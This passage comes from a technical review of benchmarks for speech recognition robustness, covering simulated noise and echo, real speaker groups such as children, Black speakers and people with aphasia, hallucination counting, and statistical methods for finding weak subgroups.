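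Speech Robust Bench covers many factors but omits others, such as telephone codecs and lost data packets, although its resampling removes some of the same frequencies as a phone line. It also applies its distortions one at a time, so it can't measure interactions such as that between noise and echo. Testing every pair of 20 distortions at four severities each would take 190 × 16 = 3,040 conditions, so researchers have to choose which combinations to test.

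Some of the special effects may matter little in practice. Few people need a transcript of a voice raised by an octave, though online videos do contain such effects. Faster speech is more relevant, since people differ in how fast they talk. *PAREDA* (2026) speeds up natural conversation rather than audiobooks, using its collection of discussions among researchers. At 1.5 times the normal speed, Whisper's error rate on Australian speakers rose from 18.2% to 26.0%. Speeding up a recording doesn't fully reproduce fast speech, though, because people also slur or drop sounds when they talk fast.

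The clean recordings come from public test sets, and models still apply some of the patterns they have learned from such sets when noise and echo are added. This could bias the measured degradation in either direction. A model appears less stable than it is if the distortion makes a familiar dataset harder to identify, because the model loses an advantage it had on the clean recordings. It may appear more stable than it is if it keeps that advantage and fills in words that the distortion has made inaudible.

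### Tests of newer models

*FFASR* (Saini, Bezzam and colleagues, 2026) describes a distant-speech leaderboard, run by Treble Technologies and Hugging Face, that uses new recordings instead of public ones. The team recorded 15 people reading in a chamber without echo, kept 889 utterances, and simulated how they would sound in 14 furnished rooms with background noise. Unlike Shah and colleagues, they measured the signal-to-noise ratio after adding the room's effects, because walls and distance change the balance between speech and noise. The table gives word error rates for the 15 leading systems.

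| Condition | Mean | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close speech without echo or noise | 4.4 | 3.8 | 5.4 |
| Room, 14 dB or more | 10.1 | 6.7 | 15.1 |
| Room, 8 to 12 dB | 20.5 | 13.9 | 29.5 |
| Room, −2 to 6 dB | 41.3 | 28.4 | 57.0 |

The best and worst systems are 1.6 points apart on close speech but almost 29 points apart in loud noise. Systems that perform similarly on a quiet recording can therefore differ greatly in a noisy room, as Canary and Whisper did in echo. A moving talker added another 1.3 to 2.7 points on average.

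Saini and colleagues say that each condition varies a single factor, but this is only partly true. The first step down the table adds both a room and noise. They also group the simulated recordings by how loud the noise ends up relative to the speech, and a distant talker sounds quieter at the microphone. The noisiest group therefore probably contains more distant talkers, with more echo, so noise alone may not account for all of the rise to 41.3%.

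Katkov and colleagues tested several Whisper models and other networks on English, Italian and German speech from Common Voice. They added white noise, changed the pitch and speed, and mixed in real sounds from offices, cafés and traffic. Larger models were generally more stable but still sensitive to changes in timing and frequency, which fits Shah and colleagues' findings. The models were more stable on Italian and German than on English, but Shah and colleagues found most multilingual models more stable on English than on Spanish. There is therefore no simple rule about which languages are most affected.

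*Whisper-RIR-Mega* (Goswami, 2026) is a newer benchmark, but its word error rates seem too high. It pairs LibriSpeech recordings with echoing copies and reports that echo added 15.5 percentage points for the smallest Whisper model and 2.3 for large-v3. On the clean recordings, it reports word error rates of 54.9% and 29.0% for these models, whereas other studies put large-v3 at around 2% on the same audiobooks. The character error rates, which count wrong letters instead of words, are only 3.7% and 3.1%. A wrong word normally contains at least one wrong character, and English words average five or six characters with the space, so a character error rate of 3.7% should mean a word error rate of about 20% at most.

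The word scores are therefore probably faulty, perhaps because formatting differences were counted as errors. Echo added the fewest character errors for Whisper medium, not large-v3, so the ranking also depends on the measure. Goswami sometimes calls the room responses real, but his related-work list and *RIR-Mega-Speech* both describe the collection they come from as simulated. The benchmark supports the general finding that echo harms small models more, but its exact figures shouldn't be used to compare models.

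### Combined distortions

*Mega-ASR* (Xie, Pang and colleagues, 2026) simulates seven effects, including noise, distance, obstruction, echo and gaps in transmission. It combines two to five of these at a time into 54 scenarios, such as a distant voice in an echoing church. An automated check removes physically impossible combinations. Most of the 2.4 million clips are for training, but it also includes a test set of 3,500 simulated and 1,500 real recordings in English and Mandarin.

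The test set can't show how much worse combinations are than single effects. On real recordings, Whisper large-v3 had an error rate of 16.6% with noise and 8.9% with mixed effects. Six of the seven existing models in the comparison did better on the mixed recordings than on the noisy ones. Mixed effects are unlikely to be easier in general, so the noisy recordings are probably more severely distorted or contain harder speech.

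### Whether simulated results carry over to real recordings

The most direct way to check a simulation is to record the same speech in a real room and in a studio. In *Realistic multi-microphone data simulation for distant speech recognition* (2017), four people read sentences in an apartment and then repeated them in a studio. The researchers measured the room's response at each speaking position and applied it to the studio recordings. With a single distant microphone, one recogniser had an error rate of 39.8% on the real recordings and 41.1% on the simulated ones. A weaker recogniser had error rates of 62.2% and 64.7%. *Deep Learning for Distant Speech Recognition* (2017), which seems to describe the same or a closely related experiment, reports an average difference of about 6% of the error rate. Careful simulation can evidently produce error rates close to those on real recordings, although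 these recognisers are far older than any in use today.

Saini and colleagues made a similar check with current systems. They applied measured and simulated responses of one office laboratory to the same speech, and the average error rate was 29.0% with the measured responses and 27.7% with the simulated ones. For individual systems, the difference ranged from 2.5 points in one direction to 2.8 in the other. This supports the simulation of that room, but the "measured" recordings are still studio speech combined with a room response, so they don't show how well the test predicts errors on people talking in an office. Most of the researchers work for Treble, which has a commercial interest in the result.

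The type of simulation matters. Götz, Nielsen and colleagues (2025), in *Room-acoustic simulations as an alternative to measurements for audio-algorithm evaluation*, compared a simulation that treats sound as waves with two simpler ones that treat it as rays. They tested programs that remove echo or estimate a speaker's distance, not speech recognisers. For one echo-removal program, quality scores in simulated rooms correlated with those in measured rooms at 0.92 for the wave simulation, but only 0.68 and 0.28 for the other two. The simulations also differed in how they represented walls and loudspeakers, and this study too comes from Treble. Still, these differences are a reason to check which simulator a benchmark used before relying on its results for echo.

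Speech Robust Bench includes recordings that can be used to check its artificial echo and room responses against the effect of real distance. In the meetings and dinner parties, a microphone worn by the speaker and another in the room picked up the same speech, so the difference between their error rates shows how much real distance raises the error rate. The next table compares this difference with the increase from artificial echo and room responses on LibriSpeech, in percentage points.

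| Model | Artificial echo and rooms | Real meetings (AMI) | Real dinner parties (CHiME-6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper large-v2 | 3.0 | 13.4 | 27.0 |
| Whisper medium | 3.8 | 13.4 | 27.8 |
| Parakeet RNN-T 1.1B | 8.0 | 18.9 | 28.6 |
| Parakeet CTC 1.1B | 9.1 | 18.0 | 26.7 |
| Canary-1b | 9.3 | 17.8 | 26.8 |

The Whisper models lose less accuracy than the Nvidia models in the meetings, as expected from the artificial test, but all five models lose about the same amount at the dinner parties. Besides adding echo, real distance makes background noise and other voices relatively louder, and these may have mattered more than echo at the dinner parties.

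The finding may not apply to Canary's successor, Canary-1B-v2, either. Xie and colleagues report that its error rate on the VOiCES recordings from real rooms is 11.65%, compared with 11.79% for Whisper large-v3.

The results for noise are similar. CHiME-4 has real recordings from a bus, a café, a pedestrian area and a street junction, and simulated ones that mix clean speech with background noise. In Xie and colleagues' results for 11 existing models, the real and simulated recordings rank 43 of the 55 pairs of models in the same order (Kendall's τ = 0.56). Gemini 3 Flash accounts for half of the disagreements, since it ranks first on the simulated recordings and seventh on the real ones. The simulated recordings would be a reasonable guide for choosing a good model, but a poor one for ranking close competitors.

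Individual models can do much better or worse in simulated noise than in real noise. On Xie and colleagues' own test set, GPT-4o Transcribe had an error rate of 13.2% in real noise and 45.8% in simulated noise, while Kimi-Audio had 35.1% and 14.6%. The real and simulated clips contain different speech, and there may be only about 200 real clips for each condition, so a few long invented passages could have produced either of the high figures. Still, a developer who had tested only on the simulated clips would have chosen Kimi-Audio, which had the higher error rate in real noise.

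A test on simulated recordings can also fail to show an improvement that appears on real ones. *Scenario Aware Speech Recognition* (2021) gave a recogniser extra information about the acoustic surroundings. On CHiME-4, where the error rates on real and simulated recordings had been similar, this lowered the rate on real recordings from 11.68% to 10.29% but left the rate on simulated recordings at about 12%.

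These results are more encouraging than those of Taori and colleagues, who found only a weak link between robustness to artificial changes in photographs and robustness to natural ones. Training on simulated distortions can also help with real ones. After Xie and colleagues trained Qwen3-ASR on their simulated clips, its error rate fell from 7.5% to 6.3% on real noisy recordings and from 10.4% to 8.6% on real echoing ones. They had adjusted the simulation to match real recordings, which probably contributed to the improvement.

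One reason for the remaining differences is that people change how they speak in noise, typically by raising their voices. Boril, Krishnamurthy and Hansen (2009) rank this change, called the Lombard effect, alongside noise as a dominant cause of recognition errors in difficult real conditions. Adding traffic noise to an audiobook doesn't change the reader's voice, so testing for the Lombard effect requires recordings of people who could hear the noise while they spoke.

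## Real recordings grouped by a known factor

To test factors that are hard to simulate, researchers group recordings of real people by one characteristic, such as the speaker's age, and compare the groups' error rates. Raising the pitch of an adult's voice doesn't turn it into a child's, for example, and no filter reproduces the speech of someone who struggles to find words after a brain injury.

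This comparison is less controlled than one between two copies of the same sentence. If the children's recordings come from one collection and the adults' from another, the difference between their error rates has two parts:

WER(children, collection 1) − WER(adults, collection 2) = [WER(children, collection 1) − WER(adults, collection 1)] + [WER(adults, collection 1) − WER(adults, collection 2)]

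The first bracket is the effect of the speaker's age. The second is the effect of everything else that differs between the collections, such as microphones, wording and transcription habits. If collection 1 contains no adults, researchers can measure only the sum of the two effects, a problem statisticians call confounding.

### How WildASR is built

*Back to Basics* (Tay, Ma and colleagues, 2026) presents WildASR, a benchmark that Boson AI released in March 2026. It covers English, Chinese, Japanese and Korean, and groups the difficulties by where people speak, who they are and what they say. The researchers used it to test seven systems.

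| Axis | Conditions | Languages | Recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment | Echo, distance, phone codecs, noise gaps, clipping | All four | Read sentences (FLEURS) and conversations (MagicData), altered by software |
| Speaker | Children, older adults, accents | English and Chinese | Several separate collections |
| Language use | Short utterances, cut-off sentences, switching between languages | All four | YouTube speech (YODAS) and a collection of mixed-language speech |

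All the speech in WildASR comes from people, but the environmental conditions are simulated. The researchers added echo with reverberation times of up to 1.6 seconds, placed the speaker up to 16 metres from a virtual microphone, and passed the sound through two telephone codecs. They also inserted three or five short bursts of steady noise between stretches of speech, and flattened the loudest parts of the waveform, as an overloaded microphone does. Like Speech Robust Bench, this part tests models on distorted recordings. The other two axes group recordings by a property of the speaker or the speech, though the researchers made the cut-off sentences by editing longer ones.

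### One bad system in an average

Gemini 3 Pro has an average error rate of 3.8% on clean read speech, 52.7% on short utterances and 61.2% on conversations with noise gaps. Each figure averages the word error rate in English with the character error rate in the other three languages.

The rise from 3.8% to 61.2% reflects a change to conversational speech as well as the added noise. With the same noise gaps in read sentences, Gemini 3 Pro averaged only about 6.5%. Across the seven systems, noise gaps added 2.5 points on read English and 67.7 on English conversation. Some conversational turns are as short as "ah yeah", so the inserted noise, which lasts up to two seconds, could be longer than the speech.

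The seven systems' error rates average 138.7% on Japanese conversation with noise gaps and 140.5% on Korean. These averages are a poor guide to a typical system because a single very high error rate can raise them sharply. For example, if six systems had an error rate of 50% in Korean, a seventh at about 680% would produce the same average.

The separate results for read English show the same problem on a smaller scale. The medians below are calculated from those results, and all figures are word error rates in per cent.

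| Condition | Mean of seven | Median | Worst system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 4.1 | 3.6 | 6.0 (Nova 2) |
| Echo | 9.5 | 5.1 | 31.0 (Nova 2) |
| Distance | 15.8 | 6.5 | 71.0 (Nova 2) |
| Landline codec (G.711) | 10.4 | 4.2 | 48.3 (Qwen2-Audio) |
| Mobile codec (GSM) | 5.2 | 4.3 | 8.8 (Qwen2-Audio) |
| Noise gaps | 6.7 | 5.5 | 11.3 (Scribe V1) |
| Clipping | 15.6 | 8.5 | 60.4 (Nova 2) |

A landline raises the mean error rate by 6.3 points, but by only about 0.3 points if Qwen2-Audio is excluded. Qwen2-Audio has a much lower error rate with the mobile codec than with the landline codec, although the mobile codec is harder for all six other systems. Its 48.3% error rate on the landline therefore probably reflects an unusual failure rather than a general weakness on phone calls. The systems' separate results are more useful than the mean to a developer choosing among them.

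### Children, older adults and accents

The next table gives the English results for the speaker groups, again in per cent, beside each system's error rate on clean read sentences.

| System | Clean read speech | Older adults | Accents | Children |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nova 2 | 6.0 | 2.9 | 6.6 | 27.4 |
| GPT-4o Transcribe | 2.8 | 1.1 | 2.6 | 29.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.6 | 1.8 | 5.0 | 25.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.8 | 0.7 | 3.0 | 18.2 |
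| Qwen2-Audio | 5.8 | 1.5 | 6.8 | 26.7 |
| Scribe V1 | 3.6 | 0.8 | 2.2 | 29.3 |
| Whisper Large V3 | 4.2 | 0.2 | 4.1 | 21.7 |

All seven systems do better on speech from older adults than on ordinary read sentences. Ageing is unlikely to make speech easier to recognise, so the older-adult collection must be easier in some other way. It comes from GLOBE, a corpus of high-quality recordings made for speech synthesis, and "older" means 50 or over. Whisper's error rate is 4 points lower on the older speakers. If age itself added one point, the other differences between the collections would have to lower the error rate by 5 points.

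Tay and colleagues tried to limit confounding by picking recordings in which the effects of age on the voice were the dominant feature. That could remove speakers with strong dialects, but it couldn't make the recordings comparable with FLEURS. The accent results have a similar problem. The researchers describe the English accents as non-native, but the two largest groups, Canadian and Australian, are native. Three systems do slightly better on the accented speech than on the clean sentences.

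The gap is especially large for child speech, where the best system gets 18.2% of the words wrong, more than six times its error rate on clean read speech. The English test has only 300 clips of children. Some come from a study of children talking to robots, so noise and distance from the microphone may account for part of the gap.

In one comparison, Tay and colleagues kept the words the same by having a speech synthesiser read the transcripts of the children's recordings in childlike voices. Whisper's error rate was 3.7% on the synthetic speech and 21.7% on the real speech, so difficult vocabulary can't explain the 18-point difference. The children's hesitations and unsteady pronunciation probably explain much of it, as the researchers suggest. But the synthetic speech also had no background noise, and it was generated from the transcripts, so it would match them even if a transcriber had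 misheard a child. The result is still a strong reason not to use synthetic voices to test recognisers meant for children.

Human listeners had an average error rate of 4.7% on samples from WildASR, so most of the speech was intelligible. This rules out unintelligible speech as an explanation for the systems' errors, though the average doesn't show how well people understood the children in particular.

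The paper concludes that the systems are more robust in English than in Chinese. On Chinese accents, Qwen2-Audio has a character error rate of 7.5%, while the other six systems range from 37.9% to 62.5%. But the speakers in the Chinese groups are quite different from those in the English groups. The children are three to five years old, the older adults come from a corpus of conversations with very elderly people, and the accents are regional varieties of Mandarin. Some of the difference between languages must come from this choice of speakers.

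The Chinese results also depend on the wording of the prompt. Gemini 2.5 Pro transcribed the audio with ten versions of the same prompt. In English, the standard deviation of its error rate across the versions was at most 0.6 points. In Chinese, it was 8.3 points for older adults, 13.7 for accents and 46.1 for children. A ranking of systems on Chinese child speech could easily change with another prompt.

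### The worst tenth of utterances

Aksënova and colleagues wanted researchers to report high percentiles of word error rate, which show when the transcripts of a few recordings become useless while the average hardly moves. Tay and colleagues use the 90th percentile (P90), the word error rate that 90% of utterances stay at or below. They plot P90 against the severity of a distortion and look for the elbow, where the curve starts to climb faster. They suggest that a voice assistant could refuse to transcribe audio distorted beyond that point.

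The figures below are invented.

| Reverberation time | Average WER | P90 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 5% | 12% |
| 0.4 s | 6% | 14% |
| 0.8 s | 8% | 18% |
| 1.2 s | 12% | 40% |
| 1.6 s | 18% | 65% |

A common way to find an elbow is to draw a straight line from the first point to the last and pick the point furthest below it. Here the line runs from 12% to 65%. At 0.8 seconds the line is at 38.5%, which is 20.5 points above the actual P90 of 18%. The gaps at 0.4 and 1.2 seconds are only about 11 and 12 points, so the elbow is at 0.8 seconds. The average WER shows the change much less clearly, since it rises by only four points from 0.8 to 1.2 seconds while P90 rises by 22.

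In the paper's example, which tests Qwen2-Audio on read speech with increasing echo, P90 rose faster than the average. The elbow marks where errors start to grow quickly, but not where they become unacceptable. A recogniser whose P90 is already 60% on clean speech and rises steadily may have no elbow. WildASR has only three echo levels, so a developer could locate the elbow only roughly.

### Counting hallucinations

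Some errors are harmless misspellings, while others add words the speaker never said. One system completed the cut-off phrase "so Putin took the" with 16 more words. For a recorded "yeah", another system output a 16-word apology for being unable to listen to audio.

The hallucination error rate, the share of transcripts that contain a hallucination, is meant to count such cases. WildASR takes it from *Lost in Transcription, Found in Distribution Shift* (2025), which uses language models to sort transcripts by type of error. When Nova 2 transcribed Chinese mixed with English, its ordinary error rate was 33.7% and its hallucination error rate was 68.4%.

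The second figure is higher because it is calculated per transcript, while the first is calculated per word. Suppose ten utterances have 12 words each, and in seven of them the system replaces a six-word English phrase with nonsense. It gets 42 of 120 words wrong, or 35%, but seven of the ten transcripts, or 70%, contain a hallucination. Only the hallucination rate shows how often a user would get a misleading transcript.

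On short Japanese utterances, by contrast, Whisper had a character error rate of 154.1% but a hallucination rate of only 9.4%. A few very long outputs could explain this, especially since *Lost in Transcription, Found in Distribution Shift* counts endless repetition separately from hallucination. The Japanese set of cut-off sentences has 195 clips averaging 1.9 seconds. If each contains about ten characters, a single 2,000-character output would add more than 100 percentage points to the error rate. Qwen2-Audio's error rate of 224.4% on that set may therefore come from very few clips.

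A language model's judgement of what counts as a hallucination is also debatable. Tay and colleagues give the example of "no I can" transcribed as "no I can't", which reverses the meaning but could just as well come from confusing two similar-sounding words. Hallucination rates are therefore a poor way to compare studies that define the term differently, though a high rate is a good reason to read the transcripts.

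### Matching Black and white speakers

Researchers can reduce confounding by matching, which means comparing only people or recordings that are alike in other respects. The best-known example in speech recognition is *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (Koenecke, Nam and colleagues, 2020), which tested systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with Black and white Americans. The study included 73 Black and 42 white speakers, according to Digital Watch's *Speech recognition systems present racial disparities, study finds*.

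The researchers matched short excerpts from Black and white speakers by the speaker's age and gender and by length, which left 2,141 excerpts from each group. The average word error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. Because of the matching, differences in the groups' age or gender can't explain the gap.

The gap could still have come from differences in wording, since a language model may handle some phrases better than others. Koenecke and colleagues therefore compared identical phrases spoken by members of both groups. The gap was just as large, so they attributed it to how the systems processed sound.

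The average also understates how often transcripts were useless. According to Stanford Engineering's *Automated speech recognition systems often misinterpret black speakers*, the systems got at least half the words wrong in more than 20% of the Black speakers' excerpts and fewer than 2% of the white speakers'. Error rates were highest for Black men, and the gap was wider for people who used more African American Vernacular English.

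The comparison was still confounded because the two groups' interviews came from different projects, the Corpus of Regional African American Language and Voices of California (Stanford News, *Stanford researchers find that automated speech recognition is more likely to misinterpret*). The speakers lived in different regions, and the microphones, rooms and interviewers may have differed too. Comparing identical phrases doesn't remove these differences. *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (2025) cites a later re-examination of the racial gap that uses the term "confounding by provenance" for this problem in its title. The 2025 paper's own audit uses a corpus from one region, the Pacific Northwest, which should make the recordings easier to compare.

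Later audits have still found gaps. *Decoding disparities* (Zolnoori, Vergez and colleagues, 2024) examined conversations between patients and nurses in home healthcare. The review *Automatic Speech Recognition in Healthcare in the Post-LLM Era* reports that, in these conversations, Amazon's general transcription service had a median word error rate of 50% for Black patients and 33% for white patients. A similar gap in a different setting makes it less likely that the 2020 result came only from the choice of interview projects. But home visits may also differ in noise, illness and distance from the microphone.

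### Speakers with aphasia

Aphasia is a language disorder caused by brain damage. *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies* (Mei, Choi and colleagues, 2026) tested six services on recordings from AphasiaBank, a research archive in which people with and without aphasia do similar tasks, such as retelling a story. The similar tasks remove much of the confounding that affects WildASR's speaker groups. The study appeared in June 2026, but the services' transcripts date from October 2023, so the error rates describe older systems.

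The recordings came from 321 people with aphasia and 216 without. All six services had error rates 6 to 10 percentage points higher for the speakers with aphasia. Microsoft had the highest error rates, 17% with aphasia and 9% without, and Rev AI had the lowest, 12% and 6%.

To check whether other differences between the groups explained the gap, Mei and colleagues used propensity score matching. For each recording, a statistical model estimates

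e(x) = probability that the speaker has aphasia, given x

where x contains the speaker's age, gender, race and education, the background noise and the number of words. The researchers then paired recordings from the two groups that had similar values of e(x) and discarded the rest. This is easier than finding pairs that agree on every characteristic, and on average it balances the groups. They kept 1,224 recordings from each group, and the gap remained.

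Matching can also remove part of the effect that researchers want to measure. Aphasia makes people say less, with an average of 27 words per recording compared with 100 in the control group. A speaker with aphasia who says as many words as someone without it probably has a mild case. The matched set kept only 28% of the aphasia recordings, so its results may not apply to the most severely affected speakers. However, the full and matched results agree. A regression that also adjusts for pauses and noise estimates the gap at 6.6 points.

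"Speakers with aphasia" is itself a coarse group. The average error rate was 13% for fluent aphasia, in which people produce whole sentences with some wrong words, and 21% for non-fluent aphasia, in which they speak in short, effortful phrases. The control group's average was 7%. The next table divides the speakers further.

| Type of aphasia | Speakers | Average WER |
|---|---|---|
| Anomic | 98 | 11.7% |
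| Conduction | 32 | 15.9% |
| Wernicke's | 19 | 17.8% |
| Broca's | 89 | 21.5% |
| Global | 12 | 30.5% |

The best service depends on the type of aphasia. Whisper ranked third of six on anomic aphasia, a mild form, and last on global aphasia, the most severe. The ranking for global aphasia is uncertain because there were only 12 speakers. But the general increase in errors with severity is plausible and appears across the services.

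Scoring rules can affect the ranking too, because people with aphasia repeat words and break them off more often. Whisper did significantly better than Amazon's service when the researchers left most repetitions and fragments in the text, but significantly worse when they removed them. All six people with aphasia who answered a question about this preferred the cleaned-up version, although a speech therapist tracking recovery might need the repetitions.

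Mei and colleagues found hallucinations in only one of the six services, Whisper. They confirmed 56, 53 of them in recordings of people with aphasia. That is at least 1.2% of the aphasia recordings and 0.2% of the others. WildASR reports a hallucination rate of 21.4% for Whisper on short English utterances, but Mei and colleagues counted only wholly invented phrases and checked them by hand, so the two rates measure different things.

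Mei and colleagues estimate that 0.06% of the population has aphasia, so errors on aphasic speech would barely affect the overall score even on a test set that mirrored the population.

### Accents, emotions and background sound

*RW-Voice-EQ Bench*, which Hume AI published in July 2026, tests more recent systems and groups recordings in several ways. Three of its four English test sets come from online videos.

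| Test set | Size | How the researchers assigned groups |
|---|---|---|
| Accents | 230 clips, about an hour | Gemini labelled 23 accents |
| Emotions | 620 clips, about 50 minutes | Hume AI's model labelled 15 emotions |
| Background sound | 460 clips, about 40 minutes | Hume AI's models detected noise or music |
| Conversation | 14,142 segments, 15.4 hours | Recorded as two-person conversations |

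People checked the accent and emotion labels and corrected the reference transcripts, which a speech recogniser had drafted. At least three people reviewed each clip, but they may have missed plausible mistakes in the drafts. Such mistakes would favour systems that make the same ones.

Among selected systems, the gap in error rate between native and non-native speakers ranged from 2.2 points for ElevenLabs' Scribe v2 to 8.0 for AssemblyAI's Universal-3 Pro. Many systems did worst on speakers from countries such as India, Nigeria and the Philippines, where many people learn English as a second language. The ten best systems had error rates of 6.6% to 13.0% on that group and 4.4% to 7.0% on native speakers. Comparing standard American English with all other accents hid much of this difference, because the second group mixed Indian speakers with British ones.

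All of the top ten systems made more errors on excited or amused speakers than on angry or frightened ones, by 3.3 to 5.1 points. The researchers suspect that training data contains too little happy speech. Other possible explanations are that people laugh over their words in the happy clips, or that those clips come from noisier videos. All ten systems transcribed the same clips, and noisier clips would be harder for all of them, so their agreement doesn't show which explanation is right.

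The ten best systems had little trouble with background music. Their error rates were 2.6% to 4.0% on clips with music and 12.5% to 19.5% on clips with noise. The paper attributes the gap to the speech in crowd noise, which is harder to separate from the main voice. That may well be true, but video editors often add music afterwards and keep it quiet enough for viewers to follow the speaker, whereas people filming on a noisy street can't turn the noise down. Unless researchers match the clips by signal-to-noise ratio, they can't tell how much of the gap comes from the kind of sound and how much from its loudness.

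The results are still useful for choosing a system. Scribe v2 had the lowest error rate on accents, emotions and background sound, while Qwen3-ASR 1.7B had the lowest on conversation, at 6.5% compared with 7.3% for Scribe v2. The results are less useful to a developer who wants to fix a weakness, because they give only a hint of its cause.

### Fewer speakers and wider margins

Compared with distorted copies of clean speech, recordings grouped by a factor are more realistic but give weaker evidence about causes. They also require more data for the same precision. Suppose error rates per utterance have a standard deviation of s in each of two groups of n utterances. The standard error of the difference between the group means is

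√(2s² / n)

With n pairs of clean and distorted copies, it is

√(2s²(1 − ρ) / n)

where ρ is the correlation between a recogniser's error rates on the two copies. Sentences that are hard when clean are usually hard when distorted, so ρ tends to be high. For s = 20 points, n = 300 and ρ = 0.8, the standard error is 1.6 points for separate groups and 0.7 for pairs. A difference of three points would be clear in the paired test but could be chance in the other.

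As with related datasets, several recordings of the same person add less information than recordings of different people. The 2020 study has 2,141 excerpts from Black speakers, or about 29 per person. If error rates for the same speaker have a correlation of 0.3, those excerpts give about as much information as 2,141 / (1 + 28 × 0.3) ≈ 230 independent ones. The study's 16-point gap is far too large for this reduction to matter, but it matters more for the conversation set in *RW-Voice-EQ Bench*, whose 14,142 segments come from a little over 20 recording sessions, and for the benchmark's individual accents, which have ten clips each.

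A study can also compare real groups of speakers and make controlled changes to their recordings. Mei and colleagues edited some of their recordings, for example by adding seconds of silence at the end, and ran Whisper on them again. The edited recordings produced 85 hallucinations for speakers with aphasia and 65 for the control group. The added silence could hardly have made the speech itself harder to understand, so the results suggest that long pauses are one cause of hallucinated text. Developers could address this by removing silence before transcription.

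## Analysing individual errors and finding weak groups

The transcripts from an ordinary test already contain much evidence about a recogniser's weaknesses. Analysing them takes little effort, because nobody has to make new recordings or distort old ones.

### Dropped words and added words

The simplest analysis counts deletions, insertions and substitutions separately. In the invented example below, two recognisers make the same number of errors on a ten-word request.

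| | Text | Errors | WER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | please move my dentist appointment from Tuesday to Friday morning | | |
| Recogniser A | please move my dentist appointment to Friday | 3 deletions | 30% |
| Recogniser B | please move my dentist appointment from Tuesday to Friday morning thank you bye | 3 insertions | 30% |

If A often drops words, some of the speech may be too faint or fast for it, or a program that removes silence may also be removing speech. If B often adds words, it may be producing text during pauses or picking up a second voice. Insertions were a sign that SLAM-ASR's language model was producing text that wasn't in the speech. Aksënova and colleagues cite another experiment in which recognisers produced repetitive nonsense on an unfamiliar kind of speech, even when their LibriSpeech scores would have been acceptable.

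The counts help narrow down where to look, but someone still has to listen to the recordings. B's caller may really have said "thank you bye", and the transcriber may have left it out.

Tied alignments can also change the split into types. If the reference is "call Anna" and the output is "Anna now", the software can count two substitutions, or one deletion and one insertion. The difference between deletions and insertions doesn't depend on this choice, because

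deletions − insertions = words in the reference − words in the output

It is 3 for A and −3 for B. A large positive or negative total over a whole test set is therefore a more reliable sign than the separate counts.

### Names, numbers and commands

Aksënova and colleagues also suggest computing error rates for particular kinds of words, such as times, phone numbers or technical terms, and comparing common words with rare ones. Insertions are hard to handle here because they don't correspond to any reference word. For medical terms, some researchers therefore use recall, the share of spoken terms that the recogniser gets right, and precision, the share of terms in its output that are right. If a doctor names 10 drugs and the transcript contains 12 drug names, 9 of them correct, recall is 90% and precision is 75%.

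*VoiceCodeBench* applies a strict version of this idea to 1,482 items in 300 recordings of people reading workplace texts aloud. A language model checks whether each transcript contains enough to recover each item's exact value. A phone number without its hyphens passes, but "dry run" fails as a transcript of the command option "--dry-run" because a computer would not accept it. The table shows results for five of the 19 configurations, in per cent.

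| System | WER | Items recovered | Recordings with every item right |
|---|---|---|---|
| AssemblyAI Universal-3 Pro (whole files) | 4.3 | 84.5 | 50.3 |
| Google Chirp 3 (whole files) | 5.8 | 88.8 | 60.3 |
| OpenAI gpt-live-transcribe (streaming) | 5.9 | 91.8 | 68.7 |
| Deepgram Nova-3 (whole files) | 8.2 | 90.9 | 68.7 |
| Nvidia Parakeet TDT 0.6B v3 (whole files) | 9.3 | 78.6 | 37.3 |

AssemblyAI's system has the lowest word error rate of the 19 systems but ranks twelfth at recovering items exactly. Deepgram's system makes almost twice as many word errors but recovers more items. The word error rate ignores punctuation, which the hardest items depend on. The median system recovered 46.8% of web addresses and 52.0% of commands, while all the systems together recovered 93.7% of numbers, dates and measurements.

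Across the 19 configurations, the rank correlation between word error rate and items recovered is −0.28. An earlier version of the study reported −0.73 for 12 configurations, which would have made word error rate a fairly good guide to items recovered. The researchers have since stopped counting "212-555-0100" as an error when the reference spells out the digits, but they also added seven configurations, so it isn't clear which change weakened the correlation. With only 19 points, the 95% interval is roughly −0.65 to 0.20, and several configurations come from the same company. The individual reversals in the table are better evidence than the correlation that the two measures can rank configurations differently.

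*Toward Practical Automatic Speech Recognition and Post-Processing* (2023) proposes a benchmark that would explain errors at two levels. The speech level concerns whether the system recognised what the person said, and the text level concerns whether the result is readable. Writing "500 micrograms" for 500 milligrams would be a speech-level error, and a formatting program could not recover the right dose. Writing "dry run" without its hyphens is closer to a text-level error, because the system recognised the words correctly and a program that formats commands might repair it.

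### Searching combinations of labels

Errors may also be concentrated in certain kinds of recordings. An analyst could compare men with women or fast speech with slow speech, but a weakness may appear only when several conditions coincide. DivExplorer, a program that Pastor, de Alfaro and Baralis, in *Looking for Trouble*, introduced for classifiers, searches the combinations automatically. Koudounas, Pastor and colleagues, in *Towards Comprehensive Subgroup Performance Analysis in Speech Models*, applied it to speech as follows:

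1. They label every utterance with whatever they know or can compute, such as the speaker's gender, the speaking rate, the length and the number of pauses.
2. They divide each numerical label into low, medium and high, with about a third of the utterances in each.
3. The program lists every combination of labels that covers at least 3% of the utterances. If a combination is too rare, adding another label can only make it rarer, so the program can skip all its extensions.
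4. For each group, it subtracts the average error rate of the whole test set from that of the group.
5. It ranks the groups by this gap and computes a t value for each, which is the gap divided by its standard error:

t = (group mean − overall mean) / √(s²(group) / n(group) + s²(all) / n(all))

Here s² is the variance of the utterances' error rates and n is their number.

The clean LibriSpeech test set has 2,620 utterances. The search covered the 2,414 groups that were large enough to include and took 0.14 seconds. A small wav2vec 2.0 model had an average error rate of 6.06%. Its error rate was highest, at 17.30%, for women speaking fast in short utterances with few pauses, compared with 9.89% for men under the same conditions. No single label produced a gap nearly as large as the worst combination. A larger wav2vec 2.0 model lowered the overall rate to 3.82% and did better in 99% of the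 groups, but its error rate in the small model's worst group was still 11.33%.

The researchers use the Shapley value, a method from game theory, to divide a group's gap among its labels. Each label's share is the average amount it adds to the gap, taken over every possible order of adding the labels. Suppose the gap is 4 points for fast speech, 3 for short utterances, and 11 for utterances that are both fast and short. Fast speech adds 4 points if it comes first and 11 − 3 = 8 if it comes second, so its share is 6. The share of short utterances is (3 + 7) / 2 = 5, and the two shares add up to 11. These shares describe how the gap arises in this test set, but they don't show that speed causes 6 points of error.

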